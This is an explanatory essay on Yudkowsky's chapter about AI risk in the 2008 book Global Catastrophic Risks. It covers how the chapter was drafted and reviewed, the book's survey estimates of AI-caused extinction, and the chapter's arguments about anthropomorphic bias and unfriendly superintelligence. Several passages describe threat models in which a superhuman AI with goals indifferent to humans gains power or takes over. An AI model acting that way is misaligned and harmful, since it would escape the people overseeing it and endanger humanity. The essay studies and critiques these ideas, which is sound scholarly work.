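# The AI chapter in the 2008 book Global Catastrophic Risks and how academics used it

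## What was the 2008 book, and who wrote its chapter on AI?

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, has 22 chapters on disasters that could seriously harm people worldwide, such as asteroid strikes, pandemics and nuclear war. Oxford University Press published the hardback on 3 July 2008 and a paperback in 2011. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked for a small American non-profit and held no university post, wrote Chapter 15, "Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk". It is about the possibility that people will build a machine more intelligent than themselves, which might wipe humanity out or protect it from most other dangers.

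Oxford's web page for Bostrom and Ćirković's book advertises "25 leading experts", which matches the contents list if the editors are counted. The cosmologist Martin Rees, then President of the Royal Society, wrote a foreword. Most of it concerns climate change, the loss of species, and the weapons that small groups may soon be able to make. Rees gives AI two sentences near the end, asking what will become of it and answering that a superintelligent machine "could be the last invention that humans need ever make". He then tells readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringe of science fiction, which was about as far as a sympathetic senior scientist would go in 2008.

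### The terms

Bostrom and Ćirković acknowledge at the start that "global catastrophic risk" has no sharp definition. They use it loosely for a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars would not be a global catastrophe, but an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars would be, even if some region escaped it. The editors deliberately leave the cases in between vague. By this measure, global catastrophes have happened many times, and their partial list includes the Black Death, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

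They also place risks on a grid of scope and intensity. Scope is how many people a disaster would affect: a single person, a locality, a large part of humanity, or all future generations. Intensity runs from imperceptible through endurable to terminal. Losing one hair, for example, affects a single person and is imperceptible. A global catastrophic risk must be at least global in scope and at least endurable in intensity. An existential risk is terminal and affects all future generations.

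An existential risk is one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life, or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically compared with what would otherwise have been possible. Humanity could therefore survive an existential catastrophe but remain permanently in a wretched or stunted condition. Because nobody can recover from such an event, nobody can learn to avoid it by trial and error, and precautions must come first. Bostrom and Ćirković say that how much worse it would be than a catastrophe humanity recovers from depends on how much weight one gives to people who do not yet exist. They note that on many theories that add up welfare across everyone, present and future, doing the most good means, for practical purposes, minimising existential risk.

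Readers of Yudkowsky's chapter need to know a few more terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can handle the wide range of tasks that humans can, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's own term, both for an AI whose makers have given it specified benevolent motives and for the techniques needed to build one. The capital F distinguishes the term from the everyday word. An unfriendly AI is a powerful AI whose goals do not include human welfare, though it need not be hostile. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI gets better at improving itself, and an intelligence explosion is the runaway growth in ability that might result.

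### The people and their institutes

Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre he founded at Oxford in 2005 that closed in April 2024. Ćirković worked at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. Seth Baum's (2009) review of the book lists FHI as an affiliation for both men. The idea for the book goes back to Ćirković's stay in Oxford in 2004.

Yudkowsky was 26 when he circulated a first draft of the chapter. He was self-taught, had no degree, and signed his work as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Palo Alto, California. He had helped found the charity in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe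 resulting from an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky was not the only contributor from outside the universities. Richard Posner, who wrote on public policy, was a judge on a US Court of Appeals, and Peter Taylor, who wrote on insurance, came from Lloyd's as well as FHI. But both had standing from another profession, while Yudkowsky's came almost entirely from his own institute and his writing for it.

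The circle of people involved was also small. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a later exchange over how fast AI would improve, describes Robin Hanson as an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of FHI. Hanson wrote the 2008 book's chapter on social collapse and commented on Yudkowsky's draft.

### What existed before the chapter

Little had been written on the subject earlier. In a 1965 paper, the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine smart enough to improve itself would keep finding further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind, and he coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" for this. Rees's remark about the last invention nearly quotes that paper. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that a future with smarter-than-human minds would be different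 in kind, and he called the turning point the Singularity. Bostrom's 2001 paper on existential risks defined the category and grouped the risks under names such as "bangs" and "whimpers".

The fourth text was Yudkowsky's own *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which set out at near book length how one might design a benevolent AI. It defined Friendly AI by behaviour, as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. By 2006 he had changed the definition to focus on motives and the technique for instilling them. He kept the rule that a safety method must not depend on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because such a method fails once the AI grows more capable.

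No machine at the time came close to those these texts were about. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and in 2005 a car from Stanford University had driven itself across 132 miles of desert to win a US government race, but both were specialised systems. No program could hold a conversation on any subject a person chose, and the best programs for the board game Go still lost to strong players. Yudkowsky describes how engineers verified a chip with 155 million transistors, which is a fair example of the state of the art. A person chose the intermediate steps of the proof, a theorem-proving program filled in the details, and a simple checker checked the result, because neither the person nor the program could do the job alone. He chose the protein folding problem, which biologists had not solved, as the first feat for an imaginary superhuman AI.

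Talk of dangerous machines could still sound quaint to researchers. Yudkowsky quotes Colin Allen and two colleagues, who wrote in a 2006 journal issue on machine ethics that HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*, "remains fiction". They were concerned with ordinary software that was already making decisions about people's lives.

### How Yudkowsky wrote it

By January 2006, Yudkowsky had searched for earlier work on the dangers of AI and found very little. In his draft of 31 August that year, he wrote that the technical literature contained virtually no discussion of the subject and that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite" (Yudkowsky, 2006).

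Taken literally, this is too strong, since the printed chapter's reference list includes Good, Vinge and Bostrom. He presumably meant that nobody had published a substantial technical treatment of the problem, which holds up fairly well. (He does not seem to have counted *Creating Friendly AI*, which his own institute had issued, since it is missing from the printed list.) The passage was cut before publication, and the printed chapter instead has a more careful account of a literature search that found mainly brief, non-technical papers with almost no references in common except Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. In a footnote he mentions an exception, the 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which had a section on the field's ethics and risks that mentioned Good's intelligence explosion.

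Yudkowsky shared his drafts unusually widely. In *Two draft papers*, an email of 4 June 2006, he sent eight mailing lists links to this chapter and his other one, on cognitive biases, which he advised people to read first. He warned that he might have little time for further editing but said he could still correct "any gross mistakes". The recipients were mostly people who already took the subject seriously, including transhumanists, who favour using technology to transcend human limits, the institute's volunteers and a list devoted to AGI. They were well placed to catch errors, but their responses were a poor guide to whether a sceptical AI researcher would accept the premises. One reader, Bill Hibbard, did object at length to the chapter's use of his work, and the printed version has a footnote on the exchange.

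In the same email, sent two years before Oxford published the book, Yudkowsky called the AI chapter "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked that any links to *Creating Friendly AI* now point to it. The chapter, which would take up 38 pages in print, replaced a text of some 280 pages. From the beginning, it was both an entry in the editors' survey of catastrophes and the Singularity Institute's recommended introduction for newcomers.

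In June the chapter was still titled "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk". By the end of August it had the title that Oxford printed, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". Yudkowsky explains in the text that he did not want a title that mentioned only the danger, arguing that underestimating AI means underestimating both the harm it could do and the good, including its potential to solve other existential risks.

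Yudkowsky thanks thirteen people for comments in the August draft and ten in the printed chapter. Both lists include Hanson, Hibbard and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose praise for *Creating Friendly AI* appears at the front of that document. The printed list leaves out Bostrom, Ćirković and Eric Baum (a different person from the reviewer). Bostrom and Ćirković may be missing because editors often go unthanked in their own books. The editors credit the physicist Cosma Shalizi with a close critical reading of an entire draft of the book.

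Yudkowsky kept revising the chapter into 2007, the year he gives in the printed text as the time of writing, and much of the revision was cutting. An early paragraph in the draft repeats a remark from the opening of his other chapter, that few people would destroy the world on purpose, and concludes that the case to fear is someone pressing a button while confidently mistaken about what it does. He cut that paragraph but kept a later remark about "someone pressing the button", which now makes full sense only to readers who remember the draft. He also shortened a long joke mocking magazine illustrators who drew insect-like aliens lusting after women.

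The earlier text stayed in circulation. Yudkowsky (2007) put a free copy on his website, still labelled "draft" and under a licence that lets anyone redistribute it unaltered. MIRI's site has a Korean translation of Yudkowsky (2006), *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, made from the August draft. People who quote "the chapter" may therefore be quoting different texts, which are easiest to tell apart by the line about there being no major works to cite.

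The printed chapter has fourteen sections. After a short introduction, Yudkowsky explains why people wrongly picture an AI as a kind of human (sections 2 and 3) and why they underrate what intelligence can do (section 4). In section 5 he separates what an AI could do from what it would want to do. He introduces Friendly AI in section 6, and in section 7 he works through two ways well-meaning builders could fail. Sections 8, 9 and 10 explain, in turn, why an AI might improve abruptly, why better computers make the problem worse, and what a machine far smarter than people could accomplish. Section 11 is about strategy, mainly whether safety requires cooperation from everyone, from a majority, or from only a single competent group. Section 12 covers the order in which he would like AI, nanotechnology and other inventions to arrive. In section 13 he complains that AI researchers do not yet see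 Friendly AI as part of their problem, and in section 14 he suspects that humanity will eventually either become smarter or die out.

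## How did the book place AI beside nuclear war and pandemics, and what did reviewers say?

Bostrom and Ćirković begin with general chapters and turn to particular dangers in Chapter 10. After their introduction, the physicist Fred Adams describes the long-term fate of the universe, and the biologist Christopher Wills covers human evolution. James Hughes writes about beliefs in the end of the world and Yudkowsky about the psychology of judging risks. Ćirković explains that the past looks safer than it was, because nobody is around to study a history that ended in extinction. The last three general chapters are about method, with Yacov Haimes on systems analysis, Taylor on insurance and Posner on cost-benefit analysis.

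The other thirteen chapters each cover one risk, and the editors sort them into three groups. The risks from nature are supervolcanoes, comets and asteroids, and radiation from space. The risks from unintended consequences are climate change, pandemics, AI, physics experiments and social collapse. The risks from hostile acts are nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarian government. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI comes between one on plagues by Edwin Kilbourne, an authority on influenza vaccines, and one by Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, on whether high-energy physics experiments could cause a disaster.

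### AI as an accident

The editors' decision not to place AI among the hostile acts fits what Yudkowsky wrote. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, his other chapter in the book, Yudkowsky (2008) remarks that few people would destroy the world on purpose, because even reckless scientists and meddling governments need a world in which to pursue their aims. In the August draft of the AI chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) describes one way people could destroy it by mistake. Researchers combine working algorithms without understanding how the whole system behaves, and they believe on thin grounds that it will be friendly. He thinks that not knowing how to build a friendly AI need not be deadly if the builders know that they don't know.

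Placing AI under unintended consequences leaves a gap, because the contents list has no entry for a government or criminal gang that deliberately uses a capable AI to do harm. Nanotechnology and biotechnology have the opposite problem. Both are under hostile acts, although a careful laboratory could also let something dangerous escape. According to Baum, the editors admit in their introduction that the categories are fuzzy, since people can reduce some natural risks and many disasters would come from a mixture of intended and unintended acts. Pandemics are probably the worst fit, because plagues killed people long before modern technology existed, though global travel and drug resistance now make them harder to control. AI fits the heading better than pandemics do, because no AI catastrophe can happen unless somebody builds the AI.

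How people classify a risk affects how they respond to it. To prevent hostile acts, governments mostly try to keep weapons away from enemies. That is not enough to prevent accidents, which well-meaning people can also cause, so the warning has to reach the people building the technology. Yudkowsky wrote mainly for them and for anyone who might fund or influence them.

The AI chapter also fit oddly within its group. According to Baum, David Frame and Myles Allen argue in the climate chapter that climate change is unlikely to become a global catastrophe any time soon, though they cannot rule it out. Wilczek finds no credible risk from physics experiments. Hanson discusses how social collapse could turn a small catastrophe into a large one. The climate and physics chapters are closest in kind to the AI chapter because they cover harm that scientists or industry might cause unintentionally. They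 mostly reassure the reader, while Yudkowsky warns about a machine that did not exist.

Descriptions of the book tended to overlook such differences. The Oxford Martin School, a research school at Oxford that included FHI, lists "general artificial intelligence" between advanced nanotechnology and social collapse, in a sentence that also includes nuclear war, terrorism and global warming. Bostrom was more careful when he spoke to the science broadcaster EarthSky about a conference he held in 2008. In *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, he ranks nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and social or economic collapse high among near-term and mid-term dangers. He separately mentions powerful technologies that people might yet develop.

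### The evidence for each risk

The kinds of evidence for the thirteen risks differ greatly, and the table compares the evidence for six of them. The natural disaster frequencies come from Baum's summary of the chapters, and the 1918 influenza death toll comes from Yudkowsky.

| Risk | Main evidence | What it gives a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes | Craters, ash deposits and counts of objects in space | A rate, of roughly one event every 50,000 years or longer |
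| Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts | Astronomical observation | A rate, below one event per 100 million years |
| Pandemics | Past epidemics, such as the influenza of 1918, which killed 25 to 50 million people | A rough range, which travel, drug resistance and vaccines keep changing |
| Nuclear war | Existing arsenals and the two bombs dropped in 1945 | Proof that the weapons work, but no reliable rate |
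| Physics accidents | Well-tested theory | An upper limit on the probability, if the theory and the sums are right |
| AI | Argument, with analogies from human evolution | No rate and no limit |

Nobody can calculate the annual probability of nuclear war from two explosions in a single war, so it resembles AI in this respect more than one might expect. But everyone agrees that nuclear weapons exist and what they would do. In 2008, people could dispute whether anyone would ever build dangerous AI, as well as how likely it was to go wrong.

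Yudkowsky writes that nobody can use statistics to assign AI a small annual probability of catastrophe, as with asteroid strikes, or use a precise, well-confirmed theory to rule one out, as with physics accidents. He concludes that this "makes AI catastrophes more worrisome, not less", though it might tempt people to ignore AI. One reader searched the chapter for an explicit argument that someone had requested in an online discussion, found nothing much like it, and offered this passage as the nearest thing.

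The inference works against someone who wants to skip the subject. The lack of an estimate reflects how little people know, and it doesn't justify assuming the risk is zero. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is equally likely to be one in a million or one in ten. Their overall estimate is about 5 per cent, because the smaller figure adds almost nothing to the average. A supervolcanic eruption that happens once in 50,000 years has about a 0.2 per cent chance of happening in a given century. Someone this unsure about AI should therefore worry more about it than about supervolcanoes, even if they think the danger from AI may well be negligible.

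That example depends entirely on the figure of one in ten, however. If the higher view is one in a thousand, the average falls to about 0.05 per cent and the volcanoes are the greater worry. No one can judge from ignorance alone whether one in ten is a reasonable candidate. That requires the arguments in the rest of Yudkowsky's chapter, about what an AI would want and how fast it might improve.

The inference alone would also apply to far too much. Ćirković's chapter discusses danger from extraterrestrial civilisations, for which there are no statistics and no precise theory either, yet few people would conclude that invasion from space is more worrying than nuclear war. There must first be some reason to take the danger seriously. For AI, Yudkowsky would presumably say the reason is that human intelligence has already changed the world once.

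There is also a selection effect. If ten hazards are newly proposed, only one of them is real, and scientists have the tools to investigate five, they will probably clear four or five of these, and people will stop worrying about those. People will stay as concerned about the other five as they were at the start, so after some years those five will look like the worst hazards, although nobody has learned anything new about them. Physics accidents look less dangerous than AI partly because physicists had a theory they could use to check them.

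Yudkowsky does not fully trust theoretical limits either. In the chapter on biases he recalls the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which its designers expected to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had not considered a reaction in lithium-7, and the fallout killed at least one person. He also mentions Lord Kelvin, who concluded from several independent calculations that the Earth could not be as much as 40 million years old (it is about 4.5 billion). A theoretical upper limit can be wrong if the theory is, so the gap between physics accidents and AI is a little narrower than the AI chapter suggests. The inference is best read as a case for studying AI, and it does not support ranking AI above the other risks in the book.

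### The chapter on biases

Yudkowsky sent people to the biases chapter first because many biases grow stronger when people are short of time, mentally busy or short of information, and everyone was short of information on AI. The chapter describes experiments in which people repeatedly make the same errors of judgement, from hindsight bias, which makes past events look more predictable than they were, to the tendency of bystanders to do nothing when others are present.

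In a 2001 study by Ganzach, financial analysts judging shares they knew expected the riskier ones to bring higher returns, as economic theory predicts. When the shares were unfamiliar, they thought the "good" ones had low risk and high returns and the "bad" ones had high risk and low returns. They seemed to base both judgements on a general liking or dislike, a habit that psychologists call the affect heuristic. Yudkowsky says he did something similar. At first he expected AI to bring the largest benefits of any technology, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". After working through the problems in more detail, he ranked the benefits in much the same way, but the technologies with the greatest benefits now worried him most.

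The most important experiment for forecasting tested overconfidence. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people factual questions with numerical answers, such as how many eggs the United States produces in a year. Each person gave a range that they were 98 per cent sure contained the true answer. Across 1,000 questions, about 20 true answers should have fallen outside these ranges, but 426 did. In a second experiment, Alpert and Raiffa scored people on one set of questions, told them about the earlier results and explained the problem at length. The share of true answers outside the ranges then fell from 34 per cent to 19 per cent, still far above 2 per cent.

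Experts do no better when they have little evidence. Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it gave way, and to give a range with a 50% chance of including the true height. None of the seven ranges included it. Yudkowsky concludes that when an expert without statistics or a precise, well-confirmed model puts the odds of something at a million to one, the real odds are probably more like 20 to 1. He warns that this is not an exact conversion.

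Another experiment tested how people respond to the size of a disaster. William Desvousges and his colleagues told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and asked how large a tax increase they would accept to pay for nets. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups offered 80, 78 and 88 dollars on average, so a hundredfold increase in deaths added only eight dollars. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted, oil-soaked bird and pay according to how it makes them feel. Yudkowsky thinks people respond to human deaths in a similar way, and that going from 10 million to 100 million deaths mostly adds "one more zero on paper for our eyes to glaze over".

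These experiments are good evidence that untrained judgement about global risks is poor. They are weaker evidence that people worry too little about AI, because some biases lead people to underestimate risks and others lead them to overestimate risks. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible, which suggests that they would underrate a catastrophe that has never happened. But people also overestimate rare, dramatic causes of death that newspapers often report, and a machine that turns on humanity is a dramatic danger. Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries, and someone influenced by those films could easily fear AI too much, or fear the wrong thing about it.

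In 1982, two groups of professional forecasters estimated the chance of a political crisis in the following year. One group considered a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the other considered the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The added detail had made the story more believable. This is a reason for caution when reading Yudkowsky's own account of how a superhuman AI might gain power, which begins with protein folding.

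Yudkowsky expects readers to apply the findings about biases to him. He warns that people who learn about biases often use them only against opponents, which makes their own errors harder to correct. He also admits that he once forecast a 90 per cent chance that people would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018. He now calls this "complete gibberish" and asks where he got the numbers.

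### The reviews

Baum, then at Pennsylvania State University, reviewed the book for *Risk Analysis*, a leading journal in the field. He called it "a well-organized and accessible reference for almost all things GCR" (global catastrophic risk) and hoped for a sequel on what to do about the risks. He wrote that several chapters had missing references and that some were "clearly more authoritative than others", though he did not say which. The omission that struck him most was biodiversity loss. He also noted the absence of techniques for collecting expert opinion, such as the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several anonymous rounds. Such techniques are relevant to AI because expert opinion was one of the few things a researcher could have measured.

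Baum was particularly glad that the editors had included "exotic" risks, naming AI and nanotechnology, because these lacked strong research institutions. He thought their probability very difficult to estimate and warned that "we may ignore them at our own peril", which resembles Yudkowsky's inference but is milder. He wrote one sentence on the content of the AI chapter, reporting without assessing the claim that AI might eventually destroy humanity or, if it were "Friendly", protect it from every other global catastrophe. He was sympathetic to the project from the start and agreed strongly with the editors that nothing was more important.

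*Disaster Prevention and Management*, a journal for people who work on hazards, published an unsigned review of Bostrom and Ćirković's book in June 2009. The reviewer found the book "remarkably entertaining and readable" and praised Yudkowsky's biases chapter as a clear overview of why people underestimate risks. The review's best-known line describes the book as "risk assessment meets science fiction". The review also shows how the subject looked to a specialist in earthquakes and floods. The reviewer lists "hostile artificial intelligence run amok" beside asteroids, climate change, nuclear terrorism and invasion by space aliens, and calls them all very unlikely. The reviewer then discusses aliens in a paragraph and three bullet points, but doesn't discuss AI any further.

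The word "hostile" also doesn't fit the AI Yudkowsky describes, which need not bear anyone ill will. The reviewer praised his chapter on errors of judgement but, in passing, pictured AI as an enemy with human feelings, the first error Yudkowsky warns against in the AI chapter. The reviewer took from the biases chapter that biases are "difficult – and perhaps impossible – to overcome". That is gloomier than the evidence, as Alpert and Raiffa's training cut people's surprises almost by half.

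Only a blogger took issue with the AI argument itself. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2008) calls the AI chapter probably the most important in the book, because few people trying to create an AI seem to understand the possibilities it describes. The blogger thinks some of Yudkowsky's claims about how quickly an AI could take over the world are implausible, but adds that the argument needs only a large advantage for whoever gets there first, which depends weakly on the exact speed. This criticism is more useful than anything in the two journals because it shows how much of the conclusion remains without a doubtful premise. The blog belongs to Peter McCluskey, and Yudkowsky thanks a Peter McCluskey for comments on the August draft, so the reviewer was not a complete outsider.

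### The 2008 conference survey

Two weeks after Oxford University Press published the book, a conference on its subject took place in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008. The organisers passed round an informal questionnaire asking participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

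| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
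| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

AI is the only risk in the table whose chance of causing extinction is as high as its chance of killing a billion people. Participants thought nuclear war was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. They seem to have regarded AI as close to all-or-nothing, which matches Yudkowsky's picture of a machine that either stays under control or gains enough power to do what it likes. These ratios are rough, because each figure is the median of answers to a separate question.

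Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers, with good reason, to take the results "with a grain of salt". They do not say how many people answered. They left out blank answers, but some people may have meant a blank as zero, and counting those as zero could have lowered the medians. They also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total when one possibility is split into several named parts. Nanotechnology has two rows in the table and AI has one, so comparing them may not be fair. The participants had also chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, and people who thought the subject overblown presumably did not go.

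The organisers did not ask about asteroids or supervolcanoes, whose rates scientists have measured, so the answers can't be checked against those rates. Natural pandemics offer a partial check. The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 each killed about a million people or more, so the 60 per cent estimate for the rest of this century looks low, if anything. Covid-19 has since killed more than a million people, though people still argue about whether its origin was natural.

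No comparable history exists for AI, and the 5 per cent estimate is an opinion without statistics or a tested model behind it, the sort of number Yudkowsky warns against in his chapter on biases. His warning applies most strongly to extreme figures, such as the 0.03 per cent for extinction through nuclear terrorism, and 5 per cent implies less certainty. The estimate does show that by July 2008 the typical participant who gave an answer at this meeting considered AI and nanotechnology weapons the joint most likely causes of human extinction.

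The participants disagreed on what governments should do about it. Several wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to threaten human survival. Some advised against funding any research on AI, nanotechnology or the enhancement of human thinking, while others wanted crash programmes, so that the technologies would end up in the right hands and could be used against other catastrophes.

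## Why does the chapter say people misjudge what an AI would be like?

Yudkowsky opens his chapter by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. Building a star from hydrogen would be extremely hard, he notes, but astronomers have no reputation for promising to build stars and then failing. AI researchers do have a reputation for broken promises, so he thinks difficulty can't be the whole explanation, and that something about the subject makes people feel they know more than they do. In the version printed in Bostrom and Ćirković's book, he spends the next four sections trying to explain what it is.

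### Judging other minds by one's own

His main explanation is anthropomorphic bias, the unnoticed habit of predicting non-human systems as if they were people. He first explains why the habit works so well among humans. If an organ or instinct needs ten genes working together, and half the members of a species carry each gene independently of the others, the chance that one animal has all ten is 1 in 1,024. Natural selection can hardly favour a set of genes that almost no animal has in full. Even if nine animals in ten carried each gene, only about a third would have all ten.

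Complex adaptations therefore have to build up in steps. A gene that is useful on its own spreads through the species, and then a second gene that depends on it can spread too. Eventually almost every member of the species has all the parts. Yudkowsky writes that one robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both will have wings. He thinks the same applies to the complex machinery of the human brain. He cites research finding that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions.

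People can therefore predict a stranger fairly well by imagining themselves in the stranger's place. Our ancestors needed no other method, because every powerful intelligence they met was human. Yudkowsky thinks people still use it where it no longer works. In *The Matrix*, for example, a supposedly artificial agent is cool and blank for most of the film, but when he admits how much humanity disgusts him, his face shows the ordinary human expression of disgust.

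The genetic argument is strong for complex machinery that people inherit, but much weaker for what people come to want, since people with the same kind of brain grow up with different religions and loyalties. That distinction matters for current AI systems, which learn most of what they know from data.

### The experiment with Uncomp

Yudkowsky's experimental evidence comes from Barrett and Keil's *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996). The two psychologists, then at Cornell University, asked students about God, and nearly all said that God knows everything and can do several mental tasks at once. Barrett and Keil also played the students eight recorded stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy catches his leg between rocks in a river and prays for help. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world, but before long pushes one of the rocks so the boy can get free.

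After a few unrelated questions, the students heard a list of statements and had about two seconds to decide whether each one was in the story. One statement was that God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy. The story doesn't include this, and anyone who remembers it has probably pictured God answering prayers one at a time. Students got 38.8 per cent of these statements about God right, compared with 86.2 per cent of the statements about ordinary facts.

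Barrett and Keil replaced God with Uncomp for a separate group of 15 students. Uncomp is an imaginary supercomputer that the United Nations has built by the year 4093. Pairs of microscopic disks cover every square centimetre of the Earth, with one disk in each pair sensing and the other acting. Uncomp has no central processor, so it isn't anywhere in particular, and it can do many things in many places at once. The students heard this description twice and made only one mistake between them on a short quiz about it. They then got 49.1 per cent of the statements about Uncomp right, against 81.5 per cent for ordinary facts. Some remembered Uncomp moving about, although they had correctly answered in the quiz that it could not.

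Yudkowsky concludes that people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still picture it as human, though somewhat less than they do with God. His argument is mainly about motives, but the experiment tested where students thought Uncomp was, how it sensed things and whether it could do two jobs at once. Barrett and Keil could not have tested whether people wrongly credit a machine with human feelings, because they told the students that Uncomp had a program for emotions and another for ethics.

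The stories may also have caused some of the errors. Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts*, points out that the river story has God helping the boy "before long", *though* God was busy with another prayer. To a competent reader of English, that wording implies that being busy in one place would normally delay God in another. Westh also cites a later experiment in which Barrett and Keil let people work at their own pace with the printed stories in front of them. In one version, three invented beings with powers much like Uncomp's replaced God, and people could consult written descriptions of them. People were 92.4 per cent as accurate on statements about these beings as on ordinary facts, compared with about 60 per cent for Uncomp in the earlier experiment.

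People can apparently reason about a strange mind when they have a description of it and time to think, but otherwise they imagine it as human. Barrett and Keil thought the most likely explanation for the Uncomp result was that the idea was too new and complicated for students to apply, so they treated Uncomp as a person because that was easier. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, since AI was new and complicated to most of his readers. Wider research also supports a general tendency. Heiphetz and Lane (2016) reviewed studies of how people think about gods' minds and found that adults clearly separate divine minds from human ones when asked directly, but do so far less in their implicit responses. For machines, though, Yudkowsky relied on the responses of 15 students to one imaginary computer.

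### The alien on the magazine cover

Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with old science-fiction magazine covers, some of which showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. An alien with a completely different evolutionary history would have no reason to desire a human woman. Yudkowsky thinks the artist probably saw attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, like her height, and never considered the alien's mind, let alone reasoned that all minds have the same tastes. The physicist E. T. Jaynes called this the mind projection fallacy, which means treating a fact about one's own mind as a fact about the thing one is looking at.

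In the August 2006 draft, Yudkowsky imagines the illustrator's reply. Perhaps the alien starts out liking hard shells, the illustrator says, but once it meets human women it will notice how much nicer soft skin is and use advanced technology to make itself prefer it. Yudkowsky answers that the alien could do this but wouldn't want to, because it would judge the change by the tastes it already has. The illustrator has again assumed a human preference, this time in the alien's reason for changing itself. Yudkowsky cut this exchange from the printed chapter, which is a pity, because people often make the same argument about AI when they suppose that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see for itself that kindness is better.

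Yudkowsky recommends studying evolutionary biology, preferably with the mathematics, as a cure for this habit. Until the 1960s, many biologists expected natural selection to produce the results they would have liked, and they found elaborate reasons why it would. George Williams's 1966 work helped correct this mistake.

### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky then argues that two AIs might have less in common than the reader has with a petunia, because AI designs need not share the inheritance that living things do. In living things, once many genes depend on an older gene, any change to the older one breaks the others, so it stays almost fixed. The genes that lay out an embryo's body plan are so stable that many of them are the same in humans and fruit flies. ATP synthase, a molecular machine that cells use to make their fuel, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria.

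Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a map of every possible mind, which he calls mind design space. All humans fit into a tiny circle in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle that contains all biological life. The rest of the map is minds that nobody has encountered. The word "AI" covers most of the map, so knowing that something is an AI is little help in predicting how it will behave. In a blog post, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he calls it a trick question to ask what "AIs" will do, because AIs, unlike humans, are not a natural class with a common brain architecture.

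It is hard to say what would make Yudkowsky's petunia comparison true or false. Commenters on the blog Overcoming Bias disputed whether shared biology makes a person similar to a petunia in any sense that matters. One compared the shared machinery to the word "the", which appears in every English document without making the documents alike. A person is closer to a chess program than to a petunia in planning, but closer to the petunia in chemistry. Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim that nothing forces an AI to share human motives, and his examples establish that.

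He then asks how anyone can predict an AI at all. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can determine, for every possible computer program, whether it does even something as simple as multiplying two numbers. Engineers still make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer doesn't need to know how much weight any possible heap of steel will bear, only that one particular bridge will carry 30 tons with some margin.

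Yudkowsky contrasts this with alchemists, who hoped to turn lead into gold but couldn't explain why their recipe shouldn't turn gold into lead. He puts early AI researchers closer to the alchemists, naming those who expected an artificial neural network to be intelligent if they trained it by backpropagation, a method that traces errors backwards through the network and adjusts its connections. The chatbots of the 2020s come from large neural networks trained in essentially this way, so the researchers' hope was better founded than he thought. But he was right that researchers didn't understand what they were making, and they still largely don't. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that nobody can look at the 500 billion numbers inside a modern model and work out what behaviour they produce. Engineers can build capable AI without understanding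 it, but whether they can make it dependably well behaved in the same way is a separate question.

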